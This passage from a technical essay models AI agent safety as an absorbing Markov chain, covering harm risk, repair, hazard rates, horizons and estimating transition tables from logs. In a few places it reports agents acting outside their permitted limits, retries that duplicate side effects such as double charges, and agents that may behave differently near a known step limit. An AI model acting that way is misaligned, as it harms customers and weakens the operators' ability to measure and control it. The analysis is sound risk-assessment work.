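The rows add up to less than 1 because the rest of the probability goes to Done and Harm.

Multiplying Q by itself gives the chances of being in each state two steps later. A run that starts in Normal can be in Error after two steps either by staying in Normal and then making an error (0.94 × 0.04 = 0.0376) or by making an error on the first step and not repairing it on the second (0.04 × 0.70 = 0.028). The chance of being in Error is therefore 6.56%. In general, the entry of Q^n in row x and column y is the chance that a run starting in x is in y after n steps.

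To count visits to y, score 1 at each step when the run is in y and 0 at every other step. The expected score at step n is the chance of being in y at that step, which is the entry of Q^n. Adding up the expected scores for all steps gives the Green's function:

G = I + Q + Q^2 + Q^3 + ...

The identity matrix I counts the starting state as the first visit. For visits to Error from Normal, the sum begins 0 + 0.04 + 0.0656 + 0.0817 and converges to 5.

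There is a shortcut to the total. As LibreTexts shows, multiplying the first few terms by I - Q cancels everything except the two ends:

(I - Q)(I + Q + ... + Q^n) = I - Q^(n+1)

Every run ends eventually, so Q^(n+1) shrinks to zero as n grows, and the right-hand side becomes I. Therefore G = (I - Q)^-1. To see that the inverse exists, suppose (I - Q)v = 0. Then v = Qv, and so v = Q^n v for every n. Since Q^n v shrinks to zero, v must be zero. A square matrix that maps only the zero vector to zero has an inverse.

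For the customer-service agent, the result is

| Starting state | Visits to Normal | Visits to Error | Steps before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37.5 | 5 | 42.5 |
| Error | 31.25 | 7.5 | 38.75 |

Each step spent in a state counts as one visit, so a run that stays in Error for three steps makes three visits. The figure of 5 is an average over all runs from Normal. A third of them never enter Error, and the rest spend 7.5 steps there on average. The chance that a run from Normal ever enters Error is the ratio of the two entries in the Error column, 5/7.5, or two-thirds.

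The operator can check the first row by counting steps in the logs. If every logged run is complete and starts in Normal, and the table contains the observed frequencies, the row equals the average number of steps the logged runs spent in each state.

### From visits to risk

A run that ends in harm enters Harm exactly once, from some state y after some number of steps n. The chance of this is the chance of being in y after n steps times the chance of going straight from y to Harm. Adding over all n turns the first factor into the expected number of visits to y, so

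h(x) = sum over y of G(x,y) R(y,Harm)

or h = GR for short. From Normal, this gives 37.5 × 0 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, and from Error it gives 7.5 × 0.01 = 0.075. The same sum with the chances of going straight to Done gives 37.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.95, which accounts for the rest of the runs.

Adding up the risk at each step overstated the total for the agent that took 10,000 steps, but here the sum is exact because the Green's function counts only the steps that a run takes, and a run stops when it reaches Harm.

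Each term in the sum is one state's contribution to the risk. In the running example, all of the risk comes from Error, but a small risk in a state the agent visits often can also matter. Suppose one in 2,500 steps from Normal led to harm instead of a safe ending. The transition probabilities among transient states would stay the same, and so would G. Normal would contribute 37.5 × 0.0004, or 1.5 percentage points, and the total would rise to 6.5%. A step from Error would be 25 times as dangerous as a step from Normal, but Error's contribution would be only about three times as large.

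If the chance of harm is similar in every state, each state's contribution to the risk mostly reflects how much time the agent spends there. In the chain that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* builds for ReAct, the chance of fatal failure varies little between states, so a state could easily contribute the most just because the agent uses it most.

### Where harm happens and where it starts

The contributions give the last state before the harm, but the mistake that led to the harm may have happened much earlier. Wang and colleagues used Claude to trace 95 failed runs back to their first consequential fault. In the 88 runs from their larger collection, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came another 67% of the run's length later. An operator who looked only at the last state would often see only a consequence of an earlier fault.

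We can also use G to find how much of the risk comes from runs that visit a given state at any point. The chance that a run from x ever reaches y is G(x,y)/G(y,y), and its chance of harm from there is h(y), so the product is the chance that the run visits y and ends in harm. For Error, this is 2/3 × 0.075 = 0.05, which is the whole risk. The figure for Normal is also 0.05, because every run starts there. The figures for different states don't add up to the total risk, because one run can visit several states. They can help us decide where to put a checkpoint. If a person could safely stop every run on its first entry into a state, this would remove the amount of risk given by that state's figure.

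Counting steps in harmful runs is less informative, because five in six of those steps are in Normal and the counts are similar in safe runs. On average, both kinds of run spend 37.5 steps in Normal, while harmful runs spend 7.5 steps in Error and safe runs spend 4.9.

### How a change in one row changes the total

Suppose the operator changes the agent so that Q becomes Q' = Q + D, where D contains the changes, and the chance of going straight to Harm from each state stays the same. Write r for those chances. The first-step equations are h = Qh + r before the change and h' = Q'h' + r after it. Subtracting one from the other gives

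h' - h = Q'h' - Qh = Q'(h' - h) + Dh

Moving the first term on the right over to the left gives (I - Q')(h' - h) = Dh. Multiplying by G', the Green's function of the changed chain, gives

h' - h = G' D h

This formula is exact for a change of any size. The old forecast stays the same on average after a step under the old table, so Dh is the average amount by which one step from each state raises it under the new table. G' is the expected number of steps the agent takes from each state under the new table. Multiplying G' by Dh therefore gives the average rise in the old forecast over a whole run, which equals the change in risk.

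If D is small, G' is close to G, and we can use the Green's function we already have:

h' - h ≈ G D h

This first-order form, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* also gives for the chance of success, makes it easy to compare many possible changes. Moving a small probability e in row y from next state z to w changes h(x) by about G(x,y) × e × (h(w) - h(z)). A change matters most when the agent often visits y and the risks from z and w are very different.

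For the customer-service agent, shifting one percentage point of probability from moving from Normal to Error to staying in Normal lowers the risk by about 0.9 points. Shifting one point from staying in Error to returning to Normal lowers it by only about 0.13 points, because the agent spends far fewer steps in Error. But the error rate is 4% and the repair rate is 25%, so a one-point change is proportionally much larger for the error rate. Halving the error rate would lower the risk to 2.9%, and doubling the repair rate would lower it to 3.1%, so the operator's choice would depend on which was easier.

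### Weaker and stronger recovery

Suppose a new version of the agent is half as good at repairing its errors, so its chance of moving from Error to Normal falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and its chance of staying in Error rises by 0.125. Each step in Error then raises the old forecast by 0.125 × (0.075 - 0.05), or about 0.31 percentage points. With the old 5 expected visits to Error, the first-order estimate is an increase of 1.6 points, to 6.6%. But weaker recovery also keeps runs in Error longer, which raises the expected visits to 7.27. The true increase is therefore 2.3 points, to 7.3%.

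| Chance of repair at each step | Visits to Error | Steps in a run | h(Normal) | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.1 | 45.4 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 42.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.125 | 7.3 | 39.1 | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| 0 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 13.3% | 8.1% |

Without any repair, the risk is 13.3%, although the average run is shorter. The first-order estimate is too low in every row except the one it starts from, so it overstates the benefit of better recovery and understates the damage from worse recovery. It is good enough for ranking small changes, but for large ones the operator should invert the new matrix.

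Recovery can't remove all the risk, because each error exposes the run to at least one risky step. Even if the agent repaired an error at 95% of steps, the most this table allows, 1.8% of runs would still end in harm.

The risk also depends heavily on where the missing probability goes. If the agent stopped safely whenever it would otherwise have made one of the lost repairs, the 0.125 would go to Done and the risk would fall to 3.1%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses a harsher rule for its what-if calculations and sends any probability removed from the transient states to failure. Sending the 0.125 to Harm would raise the risk to 41.5%. (Here the exits change too, so Dh needs an extra term for the change in r.) The operator therefore has to find out what the agent does when it fails to repair an error, because a fall in the repair rate doesn't show where the probability went.

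### Recovery without a safe ending

Wang and colleagues illustrate repair with invented numbers for a chain with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing and a probability r of becoming clean again. Raising r from 0 to 0.25 improves survival and also raises the chance of being clean after 100 steps from about 0.05 to about 0.6.

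The Green's function shows how recovery does this. Starting clean, the expected visits are

clean: (r + 0.05)/0.0015, and contaminated: 1/0.05 = 20

A run has 20 contaminated steps on average, whatever the value of r, because this chain has no safe ending and each contaminated step carries a 5% risk of failure. Every run therefore fails eventually, but recovery delays the failure by adding clean steps between the contaminated ones. Without recovery, a run has 33 clean steps on average and fails after 53 steps in all. With r = 0.25, it has 200 clean steps and fails after 220. In the customer-service chain, by contrast, a run can finish safely after a repair, so recovery lowers the chance of ever reaching harm.

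In Wang and colleagues' model, once the recovery rate r is 0.25, doubling it extends the average time to failure about as much as halving the contamination rate or the failure rate. Doubling r raises the average from 220 steps to 387, compared with 420 for halving the contamination rate and 407 for halving the failure rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate, which is a fair description of the earlier step from no recovery to some.

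### Why a large G magnifies small errors

A mistake in the table's entry for a state affects the run every time the agent visits that state. In the first-order formula, G multiplies the mistake by the number of visits, so longer runs require a more accurate table.

An agent with one working state that finishes with probability 0.0001 at each step runs for 10,000 steps on average. If the operator believes that its ordinary steps are harmless, but one in 100,000 causes harm, the true risk is 9.1% per run instead of zero. Errors of this size are likely whenever the table comes from a limited number of logged runs.

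*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives an upper bound on how much the chance of success can shift when the transition probabilities change. Its main term is the square of the longest expected run length, times the size of the change in transition probabilities, times the largest chance of going straight to success. The bound is very loose when applied to harm in the running example. If the repair rate falls by 0.001, it allows the risk to change by about 4 percentage points, but the true change is about 0.013 points. Halving the repair rate is too large a change for the bound to apply. The paper recommends the bound only for picking out changes worth a new benchmark run, and the exact formula is better even for that.

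The picture is more encouraging if we measure errors in proportion to the probabilities themselves. Alfa, Xue and Ye (2002) proved a result of this kind in *Entrywise perturbation theory for diagonally dominant M-matrices with applications*. Suppose that every chance of moving to a different transient state, and every state's total chance of leaving for an absorbing state, is correct to within a fraction e. Then with n transient states, every entry of G is correct to within a factor between

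(1 - e)^n / (1 + e)^(n-1) and (1 + e)^n / (1 - e)^(n-1)

These limits don't depend on how large G is. For the customer-service agent, errors of up to 10% put the number of visits to Error between 3.7 and 6.7. If the 1% chance of harm from Error is also correct to within 10%, the risk from Normal is between 3.3% and 7.4%.

The theorem needs no assumption about the chance of staying put, which we get by subtracting the other chances from 1. Estimating it separately would be risky, because a 1% error in the Normal row's 0.94 chance of staying is 0.0094, nearly half the 0.02 chance of finishing.

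The guarantee weakens as the number of states grows. With 160 transient states, it allows an entry of G to be too small by a factor of 24 even when the errors are only 1%. It also requires small proportional errors in the probabilities of the rarest moves, which are the hardest to estimate. If the table gives a possible move a probability of zero, the proportional error is unbounded, as with the agent whose ordinary steps seemed harmless.

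### What else a repair might change

These what-if answers all assume that changing the repair rate leaves the other probabilities the same. In particular, they assume that a repaired run is as safe as one that never went wrong.

Real repairs may not meet this condition. In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or the surrounding software responded to the problem, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the fault. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Someone labelling logs could therefore mistake a change of plan for a return to Normal. Because the study included only failed runs, these results can't show how often repairs succeed in general.

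Restoring an earlier state wouldn't always help either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a rule for stopping, and the restored agent would have repeated it. They based these judgements on the logs and did not rerun the agents to test them.

Suppose the operator doubles the customer-service agent's repair rate by restoring earlier states more often, but the restored agent keeps a faulty plan and makes errors at 8% of steps instead of 4%. The risk then falls from 5% to 4.4%, rather than to the 3.1% originally calculated.

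Repair attempts can also cause harm. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a test of how well agents recover, in which retrying an action after losing the confirmation duplicated its outside effects in 53% of trials. Retrying a payment this way could charge a customer twice. For the customer-service agent, doubling the repair rate would bring no benefit if it also raised the chance of harm at each step in Error from 1% to about 1.7%.

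A repair rate taken from ordinary logs may also be misleading, because the agent may have repaired mostly the easy errors. A new tool that makes the agent attempt the rest could succeed less often and cause more side effects. To measure the tool's effect, an operator has to run the agent with it, preferably on tasks assigned at random, and estimate the whole table again.

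## Risk over a fixed number of steps and over many tasks

The 5% risk for the customer-service agent covers a whole run, however long it lasts. An operator may also want to know the risk within the first 50 steps, or over a month in which the agent completes hundreds of tasks. The number of steps a risk figure covers is called its horizon.

### The chance of harm by a given step

A run that reaches Harm by step n first makes some number of moves among the transient states, at most n - 1, and then goes straight to Harm. The entries of Q^t give the chances of being in each transient state after t moves, so the chance of harm by step n is

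h_n = (I + Q + ... + Q^(n-1)) R

Multiplying the sum in brackets by I - Q leaves I - Q^n, as in the derivation of the Green's function. The sum therefore equals (I - Q^n)G, and

h_n = (I - Q^n) G R

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the same formula for the chance of success within a step budget. Since GR = h, we can also write it as h_n = h - Q^n h, where Q^n h is the risk still to come from runs that haven't ended by step n.

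For runs that start in Normal, the results are

| Steps taken | Runs still going | Share of those in Error | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 4% | 0% |
| 5 | 90% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 80% | 12% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 30% | 13% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 9% | 13% | 4.5% |
| No limit | 0% | | 5% |

The starting state affects risk much more over a few steps than over a whole run. A run that starts in Error has a 3.6% chance of harm within ten steps, nearly five times the chance for a run that starts in Normal. Its eventual chance of harm is 7.5%, only one and a half times that of a run that starts in Normal.

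### Why the mix of states settles

Among the runs still going, the share in Error rises to about 13% and stays there, with the rest in Normal. A mix of states that stays constant among the remaining runs, even as runs keep ending, is called a quasi-stationary distribution.

We find it by looking for a row of proportions u and a number λ, called an eigenvalue of Q, with uQ = λu. One step then multiplies the number of remaining runs by λ and leaves the proportions unchanged. The customer-service agent's Q has two eigenvalues, 0.976 and 0.664. The larger one belongs to a mix of 87% Normal and 13% Error. The row for the smaller one has a positive and a negative entry, so it can't be a mix of states by itself.

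Any starting mix is a combination of these two rows. Over n steps, the first part shrinks by a factor of 0.976^n and the second by 0.664^n. The ratio of the second part to the first therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.68 at each step, and after ten steps it is about 2% of its starting value. The proportions are then close to 87% and 13%, whether the runs started in Normal or in Error.

From then on, about 2.4% of the remaining runs end at each step. Harm accounts for 0.13 percentage points of this, because 13% of the remaining runs are in Error and 1% of those go to Harm. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) proves that, once the mix has settled, the way a run ends is independent of when it ends. For the customer-service agent, 5.3% of the remaining runs end in harm, whether they end at step 60 or step 600. A run that has lasted 50 steps is slightly riskier than a new one because it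 may already contain an error.

*Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) surveys the general theory, which biologists use for populations that will eventually die out. Darroch and Seneta proved in the 1960s that a finite chain has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution, and converges to it from any starting transient state, if every transient state can lead to every other and the chain doesn't move in a fixed cycle. An agent that strictly alternated between reading and acting would violate the second condition, so its hazard could alternate too.

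Flags that can be set but never cleared break the first condition. Colonius and Rasmussen (2020), in *Quasi-ergodic limits for finite absorbing Markov chains*, found that the long-run behaviour of chains that break it is much more complicated. Suppose that at each step, a run that hasn't read private data has a 1% chance of reading it and a 1% chance of finishing. Once it has read the data, it has a 9% chance per step of finishing and a 1% chance of causing harm. The agent's long-run hazard then depends on whether the run starts with the data. It settles at 0.11% per step among runs that start without the data, because most of those still going haven't read it, but is always 1% among runs that start with it.

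### Continuous service and its half-life

Suppose that the customer-service agent starts a new run as soon as the last one finishes safely. To represent this, we send the probability of Done back to Normal:

| Present state | Next: Normal | Next: Error | Next: Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Error | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Let m be the average number of steps from Normal to harm, which is now the only ending. The first run takes 42.5 steps on average, and with probability 0.95 it ends safely and the agent starts again. Therefore m = 42.5 + 0.95m, which gives m = 42.5/0.05 = 850 steps, or 20 average runs.

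The largest eigenvalue of the new Q is 0.99882, so the hazard settles at about 0.00118 per step. The chance of having avoided harm then halves about every 587 steps (the half-life), since 0.99882^587 ≈ 1/2. If the agent starts in Normal, the total risk passes one half slightly later, at step 590, because the hazard starts at zero and takes a few steps to build up.

A half-life does not show how much the risk over the first few steps depends on the starting state. A half-life of 587 steps implies a 1.2% risk over ten steps, but the true risk is 0.8% from Normal and 3.7% from Error. That difference is more useful than the half-life to someone deciding whether to interrupt the agent now.

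The half-life is also a poor predictor of how long a particular deployment will last before it causes harm. One in ten deployments causes harm within 93 steps, and one in ten lasts more than 1,950 steps.

### When a half-life is a fair summary

A half-life is a fair summary if the mix of states settles long before harm is likely. Méléard and Villemonais give the example of a population whose size drifts up and down until a catastrophe wipes it out. When catastrophes were about a hundred times slower than the settling, the mix came close to its limit while nearly every population was still alive. When catastrophes were about five times faster than the settling, fewer than one population in three million was left by the time the mix came equally close. An agent whose memory takes months to fill up may cause harm long before its hazard becomes constant.

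For reversible chains, Aldous and Brown proved a bound on the error, which Berestycki, Hermon and Teyssier (2026) restate and sharpen in *Stationary hitting times on vertex-transitive graphs*. If the chain starts from its long-run mix of states, the constant-hazard formula overstates the chance of having avoided harm by at most a fraction equal to

relaxation time / mean time to harm

The relaxation time measures how long the starting state continues to affect the chain's distribution. It equals 1/(1 - θ), where θ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the whole transition matrix.

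The theorem applies only to chains that can leave every state, so we let Harm lead back to Error. This doesn't affect when harm first occurs. The customer-service agent's relaxation time is then about 3.1 steps, and its mean time to harm from the settled mix is 847 steps. The error is therefore at most 0.4%.

### Separate tasks

If the operator restores everything between tasks and the tasks are independent, each has a 5% chance of ending in harm, and the chance of at least one harmful run in k tasks is

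1 - 0.95^k

The risk of at least one failure is 48.7% after 13 tasks, 51.2% after 14, and 99.4% after 100. Fourteen tasks take 595 steps on average, which is close to the half-life.

Bouke (2026) notes in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* that the same formula applies to several agents working in parallel. But if the agents share causes of failure, the chance that at least one of 14 runs fails could be anywhere from 5% to 70%.

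### When an agent can avoid harm forever

In continuous service, the hazard settles at a positive value, so harm is eventually certain. If the operator kept improving the agent, and the hazard kept falling fast enough, the agent might never cause harm.

Let a_1, a_2, ... be the hazards at successive steps, all below 1. By the chain rule, the chance of getting through n steps without harm is

(1 - a_1)(1 - a_2) ... (1 - a_n)

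As n grows, this product falls towards the chance of never causing harm. That chance is positive exactly when the sum a_1 + a_2 + ... is finite.

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. Since 1 - a is never more than e^(-a), the product is at most e^(-(a_1 + ... + a_n)). The sum grows without limit, so the product goes to zero.

Now suppose that the sum is finite. Then there is some step m after which the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. If the agent gets through the first m steps, its chance of causing harm later is at most the sum of those hazards, so it has at least a 1/2 chance of never doing so. The chance of getting through the first m steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive too. The chance of never causing harm is at least half of it. (A single hazard of 1 would make that product zero, which is why the theorem requires every hazard to be below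 1.)

An agent can be certain to cause harm eventually even if its hazard falls towards zero. If the hazard at step n is 1/(n + 1), the probability of no harm through step n is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. If the hazard is 1/(n + 1)^2, that probability falls only to 1/2, so half of all such agents never cause harm.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) measures the total risk over an endless future as the number of periods at the initial hazard that would carry the same risk. Suppose an agent's hazard starts at one in 10,000 per step and falls steadily, halving every 10,000 steps. All its future steps together are then as risky as about 14,400 steps at the initial hazard, and its chance of never causing harm is about 24%.

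If the hazard stays at or above some fixed positive level, its sum is infinite and harm is certain eventually. Eubanks gives the example of someone who stores data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in a year, adding one drive every year and replacing those that fail. If the drives fail independently, the data has a 29% chance of surviving forever. But that chance falls to zero if there is any constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the drives at once.

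*Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) describes the equivalent of this condition in survival analysis, where the share of a population that never fails is called the cure fraction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the condition to the survival of civilization. They point out that catastrophe would be certain if technology stopped advancing at a level with any positive hazard. Likewise, the customer-service agent would be certain to fail eventually if its operator stopped improving it while it had any positive hazard and ran it forever.

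The theorem also covers a single run with a safe ending. Runs that end safely still count as runs that haven't caused harm, so the hazard falls towards zero as more runs finish. For the customer-service agent, the hazards add up to about 0.051, and 95% of runs never cause harm.

The hazard can fall without an agent getting safer. Suppose that half of an operator's deployments can never cause harm and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.1%. Among the deployments that haven't yet caused harm, the average hazard starts at 0.05% and falls towards zero as the risky ones cause harm and leave the group. For a similar reason, Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't be used to determine whether an agent has the kind of half-life Ord proposed.

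### Choosing a horizon

No set of logs can show whether the sum of the hazards is finite, because that depends on every step the agent will ever take. Whether the sum is finite also makes little difference to most decisions. For example, a minimum hazard of one in a million per step makes harm certain eventually, but it adds only about one percentage point to the risk over 10,000 steps.

The eventual risk is usually a good figure for a single run because the run ends soon. About 91% of the customer-service agent's runs end within 100 steps, and removing the step limit adds only half a percentage point to the 100-step risk.

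In continuous service, the eventual risk is 100% for both careful and reckless agents, so the operator needs to compare them over a fixed number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, an agent with a half-life of 587 steps is almost certain to cause harm, while one with a half-life of 587,000 steps has a 1.2% chance.

The eventual risk doesn't show how soon harm is likely, even when it is below 100%. Bouke compares two agents that can either finish a task or act outside their permitted limits. At each attempt, each outcome has a 1% chance for the first agent and a 10% chance for the second. Both agents have a 50% chance of eventually going outside their limits, but the chance of doing so within ten attempts is 9.2% for the first and 44.6% for the second.

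A sensible horizon is the period the decision covers, such as the time until the operator next reviews the agent or replaces it with a new version. If the customer-service agent does ten tasks a day and the operator reviews it monthly, the horizon is 300 tasks. To keep the monthly risk to 1%, the risk per task must be about one in 30,000, rather than one in 20. Someone responsible for the whole year should use a longer horizon, because a monthly risk of 1% compounds to about 11% over twelve months. The horizon should also be long enough to include delayed effects, such as those of a scheduled email.

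The operator also has to choose what to count. Wang and colleagues list several measures of a run's length, including tool calls, tokens, clock time and changes to the outside world. They note that repeated failures can turn a task that needs 20 operations into one that takes 80. If the chance of harm per task stayed the same, the risk per operation would fall to a quarter, and an agent that wasted most of its effort would look safer. Counting tasks avoids this problem when the amount of work is fixed. A model developer may need to count queries from all users instead. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how risk grows with the scale of deployment, because nobody can test a model on billions of queries before release.

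Some operators limit the number of steps in a run. Bouke gives a formula for the largest limit that keeps the risk below a chosen level when the hazards are constant. For the customer-service agent, by exact calculation, a limit of 12 steps keeps the risk of harm just under 1% per run. But 76% of runs would still be unfinished at that point, and nearly one run in ten would stop in Error, leaving a mistake that might still cause harm. Bouke also warns that an agent that knows its limit may behave differently near it, so hazards measured under one limit may not hold under another.

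## Estimating the chain from logs when harm is rare

The calculations so far took the customer-service agent's table as given. In practice, the operator has to estimate it from logs, which usually contain the fewest examples of the most important transition, the one from Error to Harm.

### Counting moves

Someone first labels every logged step with the state the run was in at the time. The operator then counts the moves between states. Suppose that 200 complete runs, all starting in Normal, give these counts:

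| Present state | Next: Normal | Next: Error | Next: Done | Next: Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7,050 | 300 | 150 | 0 | 7,500 |
| Error | 250 | 700 | 40 | 10 | 1,000 |

Dividing each count by its row's total gives the table from the earlier sections. For example, 10 of the 1,000 steps from Error led to Harm, which is 1%. *The optimal unbiased value estimator* (Grünewälder and Obermayer, 2010) shows that these fractions are the maximum likelihood estimates, the probabilities that make the logged runs most likely. It also shows that if the agent is a Markov chain, the starting states and these counts contain all the information in the logs about its probabilities.

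The estimate of harm depends on only ten steps. If a reviewer mislabels one harmful run as safe, the estimated risk falls from 5% to 4.5%.

TraceToChain, the software pipeline in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, automates this process. It clusters the steps into states, counts the moves, adds 1 to every count, computes intervals for the results and tests whether a Markov chain fits the logs.

### Why the fitted chain repeats the observed harm rate

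The fitted chain gives h(Normal) = 5%, which equals the share of logged runs that ended in harm (10 of 200). The two figures are always equal if every logged run is complete and the operator adds nothing to the counts.

To prove this, suppose that n runs all start in state s. Let K(y) be the total number of visits to a transient state y, and c(y,z) the number of moves from y to z. Every visit begins with a run starting in the state or moving into it (a run that stays put moves into the same state again). Every visit also ends with exactly one move, because the runs are complete. Counting the visits to z by how they began gives

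K(z) = n × [1 if z = s, otherwise 0] + sum over y of c(y,z)

The fitted probability of moving from y to z is Q(y,z) = c(y,z)/K(y), so c(y,z) = K(y)Q(y,z). If we write K as a row, and let e be the row with 1 for state s and 0 elsewhere, the equation becomes K = ne + KQ, or K(I - Q) = ne. Multiplying by G = (I - Q)^-1 gives

K(y) = n G(s,y)

The inverse exists because every run reached an ending, so every visited state has a path to one. The fitted Green's function therefore equals the average number of visits per run, and the fitted risk is

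h(s) = sum over y of G(s,y) R(y,Harm) = sum over y of (K(y)/n) × (c(y,Harm)/K(y)) = (moves into Harm)/n

Each harmful run enters Harm once, so this is the observed share of runs that ended in harm. If the runs start in different states, the same holds for the average of h over those starting states.

The proof doesn't assume that the agent is a Markov chain. If an agent always caused harm on its third error and never before, the fitted chain would still give exactly the observed harm rate. Reproducing the overall harm rate in the logs used to fit a chain is therefore not evidence that the chain is accurate.

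Grünewälder and Obermayer discuss this equality in reinforcement learning, for expected future reward. The equality doesn't generally hold for states that runs can bypass. Suppose only 100 of the 200 runs entered Error, but did so three times each on average. Ten of those 100 ended in harm, so the observed risk after a first error is 10%. The fitted chain still gives h(Error) = 7.5%, because in that chain a repaired run is no more likely to go wrong again than a new one. Even if the agent is a true Markov chain, estimates for such states are usually biased when the chain contains loops, although the bias shrinks exponentially as the number of runs grows.

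### What the chain adds

The chain is still useful for estimating things the overall harm rate doesn't measure, such as how dangerous the Error state is, how long the agent could run continuously, or what would happen if it repaired more errors. These estimates do depend on the Markov assumption.

A chain can also use data from unfinished runs. Suppose the operator stops every test run after ten steps. By then, 0.8% of the customer-service agent's runs have caused harm, and 80% are unfinished. Treating the unfinished runs as safe would give a risk of 0.8%, and discarding them would give 3.8%. With enough runs, counting every move up to the cut-off gives the correct 5%, because the chain in effect continues each unfinished run with pieces of other runs. But this assumes that the agent behaves the same way before and after step ten, and the tests provide no evidence about that.

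The reason a log was cut off also affects the estimate. Suppose a supervisor halts half of the runs that are about to cause harm, and their logs end there. The missing moves would lower the estimated risk to 2.6%, and the operator might conclude that the agent no longer needs a supervisor.

The Aalen–Johansen estimator, used in medical statistics, relies on fewer assumptions. It fits a separate transition table for each step number, using only the runs still under observation at that step, and multiplies the tables in order. Datta and Satten (2001) showed in *Validity of the Aalen-Johansen estimators of stage occupation probabilities* that with enough data this gives the correct chance of being in each state at a given time, even if the process isn't Markov. For an agent, the chance of being in Harm at step n is the risk of harm by step n.

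In *Non‐Markov Nonparametric Estimation of Complex Multistate Outcomes After Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, Vilsmeier, Schmeller and colleagues (2025) apply the method to patients who can recover from a complication and then develop it again, much as an agent can repair an error and make another. They point out that without the Markov assumption, when observation stops must be independent of everything that happens to the patient. A fixed step limit meets this condition, but a supervisor who halts dangerous runs violates it. The method also needs many runs at every step, and it can't estimate anything beyond the last logged step.

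### Putting intervals on the estimate

TraceToChain calculates intervals in two ways. The first treats each row of the table as uncertain and initially gives every possible set of probabilities equal weight. After we count the moves, the row has a Dirichlet distribution, and each entry in it has a beta distribution. If c of the C moves from a state went to a particular next state, out of k possible ones, the distribution for that entry is

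Beta(c + 1, C - c + k - 1)

The chance of moving from Error to Harm then has a Beta(11, 993) distribution, which puts it between about 0.55% and 1.8% with 95% probability. To get an interval for h, the operator draws every row at random from its distribution, solves the first-step equations, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the answers form the interval. For h(Normal), the interval runs from roughly 3% to 9% if we treat a direct move from Normal to Harm as impossible.

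The second method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws 200 runs at random from the 200 in the logs, allowing repeats, and fits a new chain to each sample. If the operator adds nothing to the counts, each new chain gives the harm rate of the runs it was fitted to, so the interval for h(Normal) is the same as it would be without a chain. With 10 harmful runs in 200, the interval is 2% to 8%. Fitting a chain to complete runs therefore doesn't make the estimate of total risk more precise.

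The bootstrap resamples whole runs, so it allows for dependence between steps in the same run, while the Dirichlet method assumes that every move from a state is an independent draw. Neither method allows for badly chosen states or for future tasks that differ from the logged ones. If the logs contain no harm, the bootstrap also gives an interval from 0 to 0, because it draws only from the logged runs.

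The intervals can be very wide for states that the agent rarely visits. In TraceToChain's chain for ReAct, the chance of going straight from the retry state to success is 3.4%, with an interval from 0.4% to 9.2%.

### How TraceToChain was validated

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tested TraceToChain on imitations of seven agent designs. For each design, it generated 400 runs from a known absorbing chain, added noise to the features that identify each step, and cut about 5% of the runs short. It then fitted a new chain to half of the runs and used it to predict what share of the other half would succeed within each number of steps up to 50. The largest gap between the predicted and observed shares was 5.3 percentage points for the worst design and 4.8 for the median design.

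Part of this gap is probably due to chance, since a success rate measured on 200 runs has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. The result is good evidence that the pipeline can recover a chain when one exists. But the runs came from a true absorbing chain, so the test can't show whether real agents behave like one, as the paper acknowledges. The imitations were based on public data that lacks the step-by-step features the pipeline needs.

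The test also measured success, which was fairly common. An error of 5.3 points would be as large as the customer-service agent's entire risk of harm.

### How smoothing invents risk

Adding 1 to every count is known as Laplace smoothing. With m transient states and two endings, the smoothed estimate is

(c + 1)/(C + m + 2)

Suppose a chain has five transient states, and the logs contain 200 visits to each, none of which led to harm. Smoothing still gives each visit a 1/207 chance of harm, or about 0.5%, which compounds to 38% over 100 visits. To bring the risk added by smoothing below 1% over 100 visits, the operator would need nearly 10,000 harmless visits to each state.

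Dividing the same logs among more states makes this worse. If the 1,000 visits were spread evenly over 50 states, each state would have 20, and the estimated chance of harm per visit would be 1/72. Over 100 visits, the invented risk would be 75%.

This follows from the proof about visits. A run makes K(y)/n visits to state y on average, so one extra harmful move out of about K(y) adds about 1/n to the total risk, as much as one extra harmful run in the logs. Smoothing adds one such move for every state. For the customer-service agent, it raises the estimated risk from 5% to 5.9%, and more than half of the increase comes from the move from Normal to Harm, which this agent can't make.

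If every logged run stops before reaching Done or Harm, smoothing gives each state the same chance of going to Done as to Harm. The estimated eventual risk is then exactly 50%, whatever the agent did.

The operator could add a smaller number, but the estimated risk then depends on the number chosen. With five transient states and 200 harmless visits to each, adding 1/7 to every count instead of 1 lowers the estimated risk of harm over 100 visits from 38% to 7%. When no harm has occurred, it is clearer to leave the harm counts at zero and state separately how large the risk could still be.

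### What a record without harm can show

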